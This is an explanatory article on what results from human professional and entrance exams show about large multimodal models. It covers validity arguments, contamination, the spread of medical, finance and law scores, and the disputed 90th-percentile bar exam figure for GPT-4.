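# What professional exam results show about the intelligence of large multimodal models

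## What does it mean to judge a model by an exam?

A large multimodal model is a computer program that accepts images and text and answers in text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), then adjust it using human judgements of its answers. Since 2023, they have announced new models partly through results on exams written for people, such as bar exams, medical licensing questions and university entrance papers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and in the same paragraph described it as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Both can be true, because an exam result is evidence about a candidate only under certain assumptions, which examiners worked out for people.

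### How exams work for people

A professional exam controls entry to an occupation or certifies knowledge in it. For example, 41 American jurisdictions have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination for licensing lawyers. It consists of 200 multiple-choice questions on seven areas of law, six half-hour essays, and two practical tasks in which the candidate drafts a document, such as a memo or a brief, from a supplied case file. (Ten jurisdictions began using a successor in July 2026.) Testers call each question an item. Only 175 of the multiple-choice items count towards the score, because the examiners are trying out the other 25 for later use.

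Seven areas of law contain far more material than 175 questions can cover, so the questions are a sample. Examiners assume that a candidate who gets most of them right would also get most of the unasked ones right. They usually want to infer something broader as well. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, which the exam board Cambridge Assessment published in 2015, distinguishes inferences about the range of tasks the syllabus would have allowed from inferences about a broader domain outside it.

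Someone then has to choose a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as good enough. A bar exam score of 265 out of 400 passes in Alabama, where the pass mark is 260, but not in Texas, where it is 270, even though the candidate knows the same law. A percentile instead gives the percentage of a reference group, the human candidates chosen for comparison, who scored lower. The same answers can therefore earn a different percentile when the reference group changes.

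Licensing bodies also rarely rely on a written paper alone. *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, José Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the driving licence as an example. The authorities check eyesight, reaction time and knowledge of road signs, then test the candidate in a real car. They leave much else unchecked. Employers, he notes, assume that a recruit can understand an order from the boss.

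Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, focuses mainly on that last kind of assumption in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, another chapter in the same OECD volume. He grants that human tests are based on deep science and meticulously validated, but their makers designed them to tell people apart or to judge a person's fitness for a task, so they had no reason to include questions on what every candidate can do. Exams almost never test basic common sense explicitly, and none rewards a candidate for writing "I don't know", although a professional who cannot recognise the limits of their own knowledge is dangerous.

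Examiners also calibrate difficulty on people. Davis gives the example of a program that could explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York State school exam, but might not be able to say whether one can fold a watermelon. He was writing when GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, was the leading system. The specific failures he lists are now out of date, but his point about exam design does not depend on them. If examiners never test an ability because all people have it, a high score gives no direct evidence that a machine has it too.

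### How a model sits an exam

To test a model on an exam, evaluators give it the questions and collect its answers. OpenAI described its procedure for GPT-4 in an appendix. Its staff used recent, publicly available official exams or practice exams from study books they bought. For each multiple-choice question, they gave the model some worked examples from a similar exam, followed by the question and its options. The model generated an explanation, and the evaluators extracted the chosen letter from it and checked it against an answer key.

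For written answers, the evaluators gave GPT-4 each question as a simple request. One or two contractors with experience of grading such essays marked the formal essays, and OpenAI marked the remaining answers against the official rubrics. The evaluators embedded images directly in the prompts for multiple-choice questions, but transcribed the diagrams in free-response questions into words, so GPT-4's marks on the free-response questions involved no images.

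In the last stage, OpenAI combined the marks using the best available approximation of each exam's scoring method. For the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, the formula for a multiple-choice section is 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers, so a model that answers 80 percent correctly scores 162. OpenAI then looked up where each score would have fallen among those of recent human candidates.

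A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and a human exam is a convenient source of one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, of which 38.2 percent drew on human exams or other pre-existing sources. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3 percent relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer, 17.1 percent used another language model as the judge, and 13.0 percent used human ratings. Exact matching works for multiple-choice answers but much less well for legal arguments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal, concludes that human examiners remain indispensable where marks depend on the quality of the reasoning.

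Reusing an exam in this way carries over the questions but not the evidence that the scores mean something. Testing specialists now treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, rather than of the test, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same view to machine learning. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives a medical example. Evidence that an exam identifies students fit to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatric residents for independent practice. Both groups are human doctors in training, a few years apart. Law graduates and a language model differ much more, and whether an exam measures the same thing in both (measurement invariance) needs its own evidence.

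Even the choice of questions can make an exam score misleading. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This is harmless when the candidates are people. But for models that struggle with larger numbers, as Bean and colleagues observed of language models, a good AIME score would not predict how well they solve the same kind of problem with less convenient numbers.

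### From a score to intelligence

People draw two kinds of conclusions from a model's exam results. The more modest kind is about domain-specific intelligence, the ability to do the cognitive work of one field at the level of a qualified practitioner. The more ambitious kind is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Both are working definitions, and exact definitions of AGI differ.

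Hernández-Orallo's distinction between skills and abilities helps explain why people so naturally draw the two conclusions. Solving differential equations is a skill, while an ability is a more basic capacity, such as verbal or spatial reasoning, that allows someone to acquire skills. A person who passes the bar exam has learned a great deal of law and must have used abilities that are also useful for other things, so the skill is a fair sign of the ability. A machine may have acquired the skill in some other way.

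The reasoning from exam results to AGI has four steps:

1. The score is sound.
2. The score reflects the ability that the exam is meant to measure.
3. That ability carries over to the work of the profession.
4. Success in many fields amounts to general intelligence.

The first three steps correspond roughly to a scheme that the measurement theorist Michael Kane devised for human assessments. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) summarises the scheme as a series of inferences from an observed performance to a score, from the score to performance across the whole test domain, and from there to performance in real life. Kane's scheme ends with a decision, such as whether to grant a licence. It has no equivalent of the fourth step above, since a licensing board can admit a lawyer without judging her general intelligence.

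A model's exam score can be misleadingly low or high. While running GPT-4 on two school mathematics contests, OpenAI found a bug that limited the length of the model's responses. It fixed the bug and ran the contests again so that the bug would not affect the published scores. Inflated scores are the more common worry. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) warns that the exams it used and their solutions are public, so some of the models may have been trained on the questions. As a check, it also tested the best performers on altered versions of the questions.

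Even if the marking is correct and the items are new to the program, the score may not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. Davis describes a well-documented case from a benchmark called SNLI, in which the program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Programs did well on test items held back from their training, and researchers took this as progress towards understanding logical relations in text. It later emerged that a program could identify the relation with fair accuracy from the second sentence alone. The paid workers who wrote those sentences had often produced a contradiction by inserting a negation, for example, and the programs had learned such habits.

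The difficulty is general, although SNLI is easy to criticise because it is not a professional exam and its items came from hurried piecework. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a run of correct answers on legal items fits several descriptions equally well. The model may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions predict the same results on every test item but different results on the next real case, so more items of the same kind may not show which is right. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4 percent of benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

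Even if a model can reason about law from supplied text, legal research also requires finding the current authorities, comparing them and citing them accurately. Reynolds recalls that vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. In a preregistered study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested such products and measured hallucination on more than 17 percent of queries. This shows that research can go wrong in ways that an exam with supplied text cannot reveal. The figure applies only to the products of that time, and it does not show that the underlying models were poor at legal analysis. Benchmarks seldom test this kind of work, and fewer than 10 percent of those in the 2025 review used complete real-world tasks.

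**General intelligence.** Hernández-Orallo reports that researchers repeatedly built systems that excelled at IQ tests, including number series and geometric analogies, but could do nothing else. Those systems were specialised programs, so the example applies less well to today's broad models. He also objected that when AI "solves" two tests, two different systems have typically done so. This no longer holds either, since GPT-4 alone took more than thirty exams and contests. Yet a single broad model can still fall short of general intelligence. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it does not learn from experience. A person who could not learn from a day's work would be strikingly impaired, and one-off written exams would not reveal it, however many subjects they covered.

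There is a further complication, which is the main subject of Reynolds's paper. Each step might have good evidence behind it and the whole argument might still fail, because the pieces of evidence do not join up. He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, Warr means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference that runs through C₁ and then C₂. Say that one study shows a model answering supplied-text legal questions well, and that a law firm separately finds few defects in memos that an application built on the model drafts and its lawyers review. Both findings may be correct. But the firm's result concerns a different system, on different tasks, after human correction, and it would support the firm's use of the tool if the first study had never taken place. Human licensing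 largely escapes this trouble, since the person who passes the exam is the person who turns up for work.

The principle is a point of logic, and Reynolds does not estimate how often real arguments violate it. He suggests that before using two studies together in an argument, a reader should compare the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period, and ask for separate evidence wherever they differ.

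## How well do models do on exams written for people?

The exam results OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023 were much more uneven than its well-known bar exam score suggests. GPT-4 scored 169 out of 170 on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination and placed in the top 1 percent in the semifinal of a national biology olympiad. Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take in university-level subjects, give grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in nine of the fifteen it took, including biology, but only a 2 in both English literature and English language.

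Its results in mathematics and programming were mixed too. GPT-4 got a 4 in AP calculus but scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a contest for pupils up to the tenth grade, which put it roughly in the bottom tenth. It scored higher, 60 out of 150, on the AMC 12, the version for older pupils. OpenAI simulated ten contests from the programming website Codeforces, allowing ten attempts at each problem, and GPT-4's rating was below the 5th percentile. On LeetCode, a site that sorts practice problems by difficulty, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

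GPT-4 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in some subjects but not in others. Its AP calculus grade rose from 1 to 4 and its AP chemistry grade from 2 to 4. Its grades on both AP English exams stayed the same, as did its score of 4 out of 6 for writing on the Graduate Record Examination.

In OpenAI's tests, the finished GPT-4 averaged 74.0 percent on multiple-choice exam questions, and the version from before its training on human judgements averaged 73.7 percent. Nearly all of this exam ability therefore came from the first stage of training. This fits fairly well with the pattern of GPT-4's scores, which were highest in subjects where much published text contains the answers and lower where a candidate has to solve an unfamiliar problem or write a good essay.

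### One entrance exam over three years

The University of Tokyo's entrance exams show how quickly such results went out of date. LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, gave the exams to a leading OpenAI model each year from 2024 to 2026. In 2024, GPT-4 fell short of the minimum passing score. In 2025, o1 passed. It was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026, a later reasoning model, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, outscored the best human applicants, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities’ entrance exams with highest scores*, published that April.

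LifePrompt converted the questions into images, and teachers from Kawai Juku, a major cram school, graded the answers, which included essays. LifePrompt also gave ChatGPT the national entrance exam and added the scores together. In natural sciences, ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550, with full marks in mathematics. The highest-scoring admitted applicant on the medical track, the university's most competitive, scored 453. In humanities and social sciences, ChatGPT scored 452 and the top applicant scored 434. ChatGPT also outscored the top applicants to Kyoto University, by 771 to 734 in law and 1,176 to 1,098 in medicine.

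The model has a large weakness that these totals don't show. It scored 90 percent in English but only 25 percent on essay questions in subjects such as world history. It still came first because its high marks elsewhere made up for the low ones.

LifePrompt ran the test itself, and its head used the results to argue that companies need to plan for AI. The outside graders make the results more credible than if LifePrompt had marked the answers itself. Both the exam and the model changed each year, so an easier exam could explain some of the improvement, but it could hardly explain a rise from failure to first place in two years.

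### Medicine

The best recent evidence comes from medical licensing exams, because independent researchers have tested models on official papers and marked their answers with the official keys. Scores were already rising fast among older models. On the United States licensing exam, *Performance stability despite iteration* cites scores of 60.0 percent for GPT-3.5, 81.1 percent for GPT-4 and 90.4 percent for GPT-4o, released in 2024. Medical students averaged 59.3 percent.

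By August 2025, the leading models scored close to the maximum on Japan's medical licensing exam. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. They turned off web search where they could and entered each question in a new chat, except for linked questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2 percent correctly, GPT-5 96.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1 percent and Grok 4 95.6 percent. These differences were not statistically significant. All four would have passed in both years under the official scoring rules. About 90 percent of Japanese medical students also pass, so the models' high scores are more impressive than the fact that they passed.

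The counts in the paper do not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models' knowledge of basic medicine is nearly perfect, at around 99 percent, and that their mistakes are concentrated in clinical questions. The combined percentages are based on 293 general and 497 clinical questions, but the paper's description of the exam and its yearly figures give 300 and 493. With totals of 300 and 493, GPT-5 scored 96.7 percent on general questions and 96.1 percent on clinical ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the clinical questions.

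In August 2026, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues published a much larger German study, *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*. They worked with the institute that sets the exams, which gave them 7,485 questions from 24 exam papers under restricted access. German students sit the first exam after their second year and the second after their fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3 percent on the first and 98.4 percent on the second. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5 and 97.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.9 and 97.3 percent. On the questions without images, students averaged 71 percent on the first exam and 75 percent on the second.

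Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that hospitals and others can download and run on their own computers), scored 96.7 and 94.5 percent. Gemini got only 26 of 3,747 questions wrong on the first exam. The exams are therefore close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to separate the best models.

Models have more room to improve on exams for specialists. Kafagi, Atassi and Kafagi (2026), in *Performance of large language models*, gave four models 240 questions simulating the first part of the British fellowship exam in urology. Averaged over five runs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.3 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 76.1 percent, all above the indicative pass mark of 74 percent, though GPT-5.2's margin of error includes the pass mark. Grok 4.1 failed with 70.4 percent. All four scores are much higher than the 35 percent GPT-3.5 got in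 an earlier study of the same exam. The models had to answer with only a letter and took less than a second per question on average, so they might have done better with more time to reason.

Results in other specialties are similar. In *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, five models scored between 79.2 and 85.8 percent on the autumn 2024 anaesthesiology exam and between 81.7 and 93.3 percent on the spring 2025 exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both times. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on an exam for orthopaedic surgeons in training. The pass mark was 67 percent, and fifth-year trainees averaged 73 percent.

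The orthopaedic study also included a check of the references GPT-5 gave for 88 of its answers. Of these, 29 answers (33 percent) had fabricated or misrepresented references, including 22 of the 44 wrong answers and 7 of the 44 correct ones. Wrong answers made up half of those checked but only 22 percent of all GPT-5's answers, so the rate across the whole exam would be lower, at about 23 percent. A score based only on the chosen option would give full credit to the 7 correct answers with unreliable references.

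### Finance and accounting

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three levels. Level I consists of standalone multiple-choice questions, Level II asks multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III adds written answers. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six recent models, and three older ones for comparison, on 980 questions from mock exams.

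All six recent models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest at Level I, with 97.6 percent, and GPT-5 scored highest at Level II, with 94.3 percent. At Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 86.4 percent, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest on the written answers, with 92.0 percent. The version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 failed every level, and GPT-4 failed Level III.

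The Level III scores need more caution than the others. The questions came from a commercial test-preparation company instead of the CFA Institute, and the researchers used an estimated pass mark. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the written answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent when the prompt asked it to show its reasoning. Patel and colleagues warn that some of this gain may have occurred because automated markers tend to score longer answers higher, and they recommend having qualified analysts check the marks. Still, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on mock Level III exams and found that the leading ones passed under two methods of marking, although their essay scores varied considerably.

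At scores this high, some of the remaining errors are debatable. Patel and colleagues give an example about the Modigliani–Miller theorem, under which, without taxes, a company's value does not depend on how much it borrows. GPT-5 chose the statement that a rising cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The keyed answer was that shareholders demand a higher return as borrowing increases. GPT-5's output included the objection that this is the theorem's second proposition, while the question was about the first. Textbooks usually divide the propositions this way.

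There is much less recent evidence on accounting. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (Gupta, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced these, so the study is a poor guide to what current ones can do. The CFA questions on financial reporting are a partial substitute. They test how well an analyst understands company accounts, which is narrower than an accountant's training. GPT-5 missed 1 of 66 questions at Level I and 3 of 24 at Level II.

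### Law

The latest bar exam results come from companies that sell legal AI, so they are weaker evidence than the medical results. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (March 2026), an announcement by the software company Descrybe, reports a test on 200 multiple-choice practice questions for the American bar exam. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored between 88.5 and 93.5 percent. Descrybe's product answered all 200 questions correctly.

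*LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE*, a July 2026 press release from India PR Distribution, reports results for the All India Bar Examination. GPT-5.5 answered 92 of 95 questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86. LeXi AI, the product the release promotes, answered 94.

Both companies benefit when general models look worse than their own products, so they had little reason to inflate the general models' scores. But the Indian exam paper and its answer key are public, and the models may have seen them in training. Neither test included legal essays or drafting tasks, both of which were part of GPT-4's bar exam in 2023. The results suggest that current models answer short legal questions well, but they don't show whether the models' legal writing has improved.

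Descrybe also found that the three general models explained 49 of their 52 wrong answers with no sign of doubt. An independent test would need to confirm that figure. If it is right, the models rarely express doubt when they are wrong, the weakness Davis had in mind when he observed that exams never reward a candidate for admitting ignorance.

### Where models are strong and weak

The table gives the highest score that a general model achieved in each of the main recent tests.

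| Exam | Model and score | Point of comparison | Who ran and marked the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo entrance, natural sciences, 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking: 503 of 550 | Top applicant: 453 | LifePrompt, with cram-school teachers marking (The Straits Times) |
| German medical licensing, 2019–2024 papers | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 99.3% and 98.4% | Student averages without image questions: 71% and 75% | Cirkel and colleagues, official key |
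| Japanese medical licensing, 2019 and 2025 papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97.2% | About 90% of students pass | Liu and colleagues, official key |
| British urology fellowship, first part, simulated | Gemini 3 Pro: 82.4% | Pass mark: 74% | Kafagi and colleagues, question bank's key |
| CFA Level I, mock | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 97.6% | Pass mark used: 70% | Patel and colleagues, answer key |
| CFA Level II, mock | GPT-5: 94.3% | Pass mark used: 60% | Patel and colleagues, answer key |
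| CFA Level III written answers, mock | Gemini 3.0 Pro: 92.0% | Pass mark used for the whole level: 63% | Patel and colleagues, marked by o4-mini |
| American bar, multiple-choice practice questions | Best of three general models: 187 of 200 | Vendor's product: 200 | Descrybe, a vendor |
| All India Bar Examination | GPT-5.5: 92 of 95 | Vendor's product: 94 | Vendor of LeXi AI (India PR Distribution) |

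Models do best on multiple-choice questions about the core knowledge of a profession and tend to do worse in narrow specialties. All four models in the urology study scored below 55 percent on paediatric urology, even though three of them passed overall. But the study had only 240 questions across 18 topics, or about 13 per topic, so a few unusual questions could have a large effect. Images can also cause difficulty. In *Performance of multimodal large language models*, scores on 208 image questions about anatomy, pathology and radiology ranged from 34.6 percent for Grok 4 to 75.5 percent for ChatGPT-5.1.

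Models' weak subjects in any one year are poor evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-4 did poorly in school mathematics contests in 2023, but a later OpenAI model got full marks in mathematics on the 2026 Tokyo exam. Calculation was also a main weakness of earlier models on the CFA exams, but all six recent models in the 2025 study correctly answered every Level II question on quantitative methods and economics.

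Progress on essays is harder to judge. GPT-4 got low grades in English in 2023, and ChatGPT did badly on the Tokyo history essays three years later. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 92 percent on the written CFA answers suggests more progress, but a model marked those answers, while experienced teachers marked the Tokyo essays. If models have improved less at essays than at mathematics, one possible reason is that a computer can check a mathematical answer, so developers can give a model a lot of practice with reliable feedback. This is much harder to do for a history essay.

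Models also seem to have trouble with questions about the right thing to do in a particular situation. On the CFA's Level II ethics questions, the four best recent models each missed 4 or 5 out of 24, and the other two missed 11. In one question, an analyst and his supervisor built an investment model for their own use and showed it to their employer, which did not want it. They then sold it to someone else and told the employer about the sale. GPT-5 identified the relevant rules but decided the two had broken them by not getting written consent first. According to the answer key, they had not broken the rules, because they had kept the employer informed.

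Models show signs of a similar problem in medicine. A physician and a medical student who reviewed the errors in the Japanese study found that the models had trouble deciding which action should come first in complicated cases. In the German study, questions that were hard for models but not for students tended to involve choosing the right next step in a clinical situation. That description is tentative because the researchers got it by asking five of the tested models to characterise samples of the questions.

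The CFA results also show that ethics is not a consistent weakness. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed none of the 12 ethics questions at Level III, but it missed 8 of the 12 on performance measurement, a technical subject. GPT-5 missed 9 of those 12, and the much older GPT-4 missed only 4. With so few questions, a result like this may reflect a few odd cases more than a real weakness.

The German study has enough questions to show more firmly that models and students find different questions hard. Cirkel and colleagues selected 128 text questions from the first exam that at most 30 percent of students had answered correctly, and GPT-5.4 got all but one of them right. They also selected 93 questions that at least two of the leading models had missed. Students averaged 56 percent on these, below their usual 71 percent but far above their 22 percent on the first group. Only 12 questions were in both groups.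 A model that scored 99 percent could therefore miss questions that most students get right, whereas a student with the same score would probably miss questions that other students also find hard.

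## What does a percentile against human candidates mean?

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, around the top 10 percent of test takers. The score depends on GPT-4's answers and how the graders marked them, and the percentile also depends on which candidates GPT-4 is compared with. The same 298 points put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile of one group and slightly below the middle of another.

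### How GPT-4 got its score

The Uniform Bar Examination takes twelve hours over two days. Half of the 400 points come from multiple-choice questions, most of which describe an invented dispute and include some details only to distract the reader. In one of the examiners' published samples, a train has hit a man's car at an unguarded crossing. The railroad wants to call a neighbour who did not see the accident but will testify that the train always whistles there when she is home. The candidate must decide whether the court may hear her testimony, and on what ground.

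The six essays carry 120 points and require candidates to know the law. The two performance tasks carry 80 points. For these, the examiners supply the law, which may differ from the real law, and candidates must use only that material. The parts generally have no separate pass marks, so good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave GPT-3.5 only the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. They ran 107 practice exams with different prompts and settings, and their best combination got 50.3 percent of the questions right. Random guessing would get 25 percent, and human candidates averaged 68 percent. The researchers expected a language model to pass this part within 18 months, and GPT-4 passed it by March 2023.

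For the full exam, they worked with two people from Casetext, a legal software company with a commercial interest in a good result. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had recently launched a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4.

In the final version of the study, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, report that GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. It beat the average user of the examiners' practice platform in five of the seven subjects, but not in torts or constitutional law. Two members of the team, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the written answers. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, from 3.5 for civil procedure to 5.0 for evidence, and 4.2 on the performance tasks. These marks added 84 and 56 points, for a total of 297. (OpenAI's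 298 includes 158 points for multiple choice.)

GPT-4 scored high enough to pass everywhere that used the exam, with pass marks ranging from 260 to 273. An early version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, scored 213, which was too low to pass anywhere.

### Where the top 10 percent came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, does not publish percentiles for it. OpenAI explained how it calculated most of its other percentiles but cited no source for the bar exam percentile. In their March 2023 draft, Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which used a chart from a recent exam to put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The chart covered people who took the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which ran its own similar exam until 2019.

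A Reuters report by Sloan put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile "of actual test takers", and Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) gave the same figure.

Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that February candidates are a poor comparison because most of them have already failed in July. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates in February 2021 were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2023, 35 percent of repeaters passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

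An invented example shows how much such a difference matters. Suppose that the scores in a group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how spread out they are. The percentile of a score x is then

100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Let σ be 25 points. If the group's mean is 265, a score of 298 is 1.32 standard deviations above it, near the 91st percentile. If the mean is 280, the same score is only 0.72 standard deviations above it, near the 76th percentile. The model has lost 15 percentile points without changing a single answer.

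The real difference was larger. On the latest July chart from Illinois, for 2018, Martínez found that GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile. (The abstract of his published paper puts it as "below the 69th percentile".)

### First-time candidates and qualified lawyers

July candidates include repeaters too. Nationally, repeaters make up about 23 percent of the group and score 16 points lower than first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half. Anyone who fails and retakes the exam is also counted more than once. Martínez therefore wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates only. No official chart exists for them, so he estimated their score distribution.

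He started from the official multiple-choice average for first-time candidates, 143.8. Examining boards scale the written marks so that both halves of the exam have about the same mean and spread, so he doubled the figure to get a mean total of 287.6. For the spread, he used New York's pass mark and pass rate in the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark and z is the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of people below it as failed the exam. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. The 2023 preprint of *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* gave the 63rd, from a different estimate of the spread.

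To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve, 31 percent of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62 percent score below GPT-4. The share of successful candidates who score below GPT-4 is therefore

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

which puts GPT-4 at about the 45th percentile. The paper's abstract gives the 48th, but its detailed results give the 45th, and 48 is its figure for a score of 300. The table shows Martínez's estimates for each part of the exam.

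| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February 2019 | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for written work is probably somewhat too low. Martínez calculated it after removing everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed, but some people pass with weak essays because they do well on multiple choice. He acknowledges that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors for the two halves of the exam to balance out. Even so, GPT-4's written work was clearly less impressive than its overall score.

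The right comparison depends on the question. The July figures are best for estimating how GPT-4 would rank at a typical sitting, and the first-time figures for comparing it with new law graduates. For a comparison with lawyers, the best group is the candidates who passed. The February group is a poor choice for all three.

Even the comparison with successful candidates is weaker evidence about lawyers' abilities than it seems. As Martínez notes, candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, whereas a higher score on the law school admission test (LSAT) can get them into a better school. Many people who passed with 275 might have scored higher with more reason to study.

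### How reliable the essay marks are

All these percentiles depend on 298 being the right score. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice half of it, averaging 75.6 percent over 50 runs, almost exactly the original result.

The written half is less certain. For an official exam, trained graders follow detailed guidelines for each question. They first mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. Martínez found no sign that Katz and colleagues had used such guidelines or been trained to mark bar exams. They compared GPT-4's answers with successful candidates' answers that Maryland had published as good examples, and it is unclear what marks those answers had received.

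The two graders also knew at first that they were marking a model's work. As a check, they gave samples to other lawyers, who assigned marks at least as high. This makes bias in the model's favour less likely, but those lawyers presumably had no official guidelines either.

The conversion from marks to points adds some uncertainty. The published total fits a simple proportion, in which an average of 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, or 140 of the 200 points for written work. A real board would scale the marks to its candidates' multiple-choice scores, so the same average could earn more or less than 140 points.

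A small error in the essay marks would noticeably change the percentile. According to Martínez, if GPT-4's written score were 9 points lower, its written work would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. On his curve, its overall result would fall from the 62nd to about the 52nd.

The pass is much safer, because GPT-4's written score would have to fall from 140 to below 112 to bring its total under 270. That would mean an average below about 3.4 on the six-point scale, closer to the 3.0 that ChatGPT got for its essays than to GPT-4's 4.2. Martínez agrees that the marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to overturn the conclusion that GPT-4 passed.

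### The original researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Martínez's preprint came out. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the estimate conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which they believed had harmed law students' learning.

Neither reason answers the objection about repeat candidates. If later candidates did worse, GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher among them, but Katz and Bommarito offered only anecdotal evidence of a decline. They agreed with Martínez that any percentile is hard to calculate without official score distributions. They could also fairly say that their draft was mainly about GPT-4's points, and the final paper also emphasises the total and the pass marks.

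Martínez's criticism doesn't cast doubt on GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. Their total scores differ by 84 points, whichever human candidates they are compared with. His own estimates also show a large improvement, from about the 2nd to the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. OpenAI's figures suggest a larger one, from about the 10th to the 90th.

### When models beat every candidate

A change in score shifts a candidate's percentile most near the middle of a group, where many people have similar scores. On Martínez's curve for the multiple-choice half, going from 140 to 150 points moves a candidate from the 42nd to the 64th percentile, while going from 175 to 185 moves a candidate only from the 96th to the 99th.

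Recent models often score in this upper range or above it. On multiple-choice bar questions, all three general models in Descrybe's test did much better than GPT-4 had, although the questions were different.

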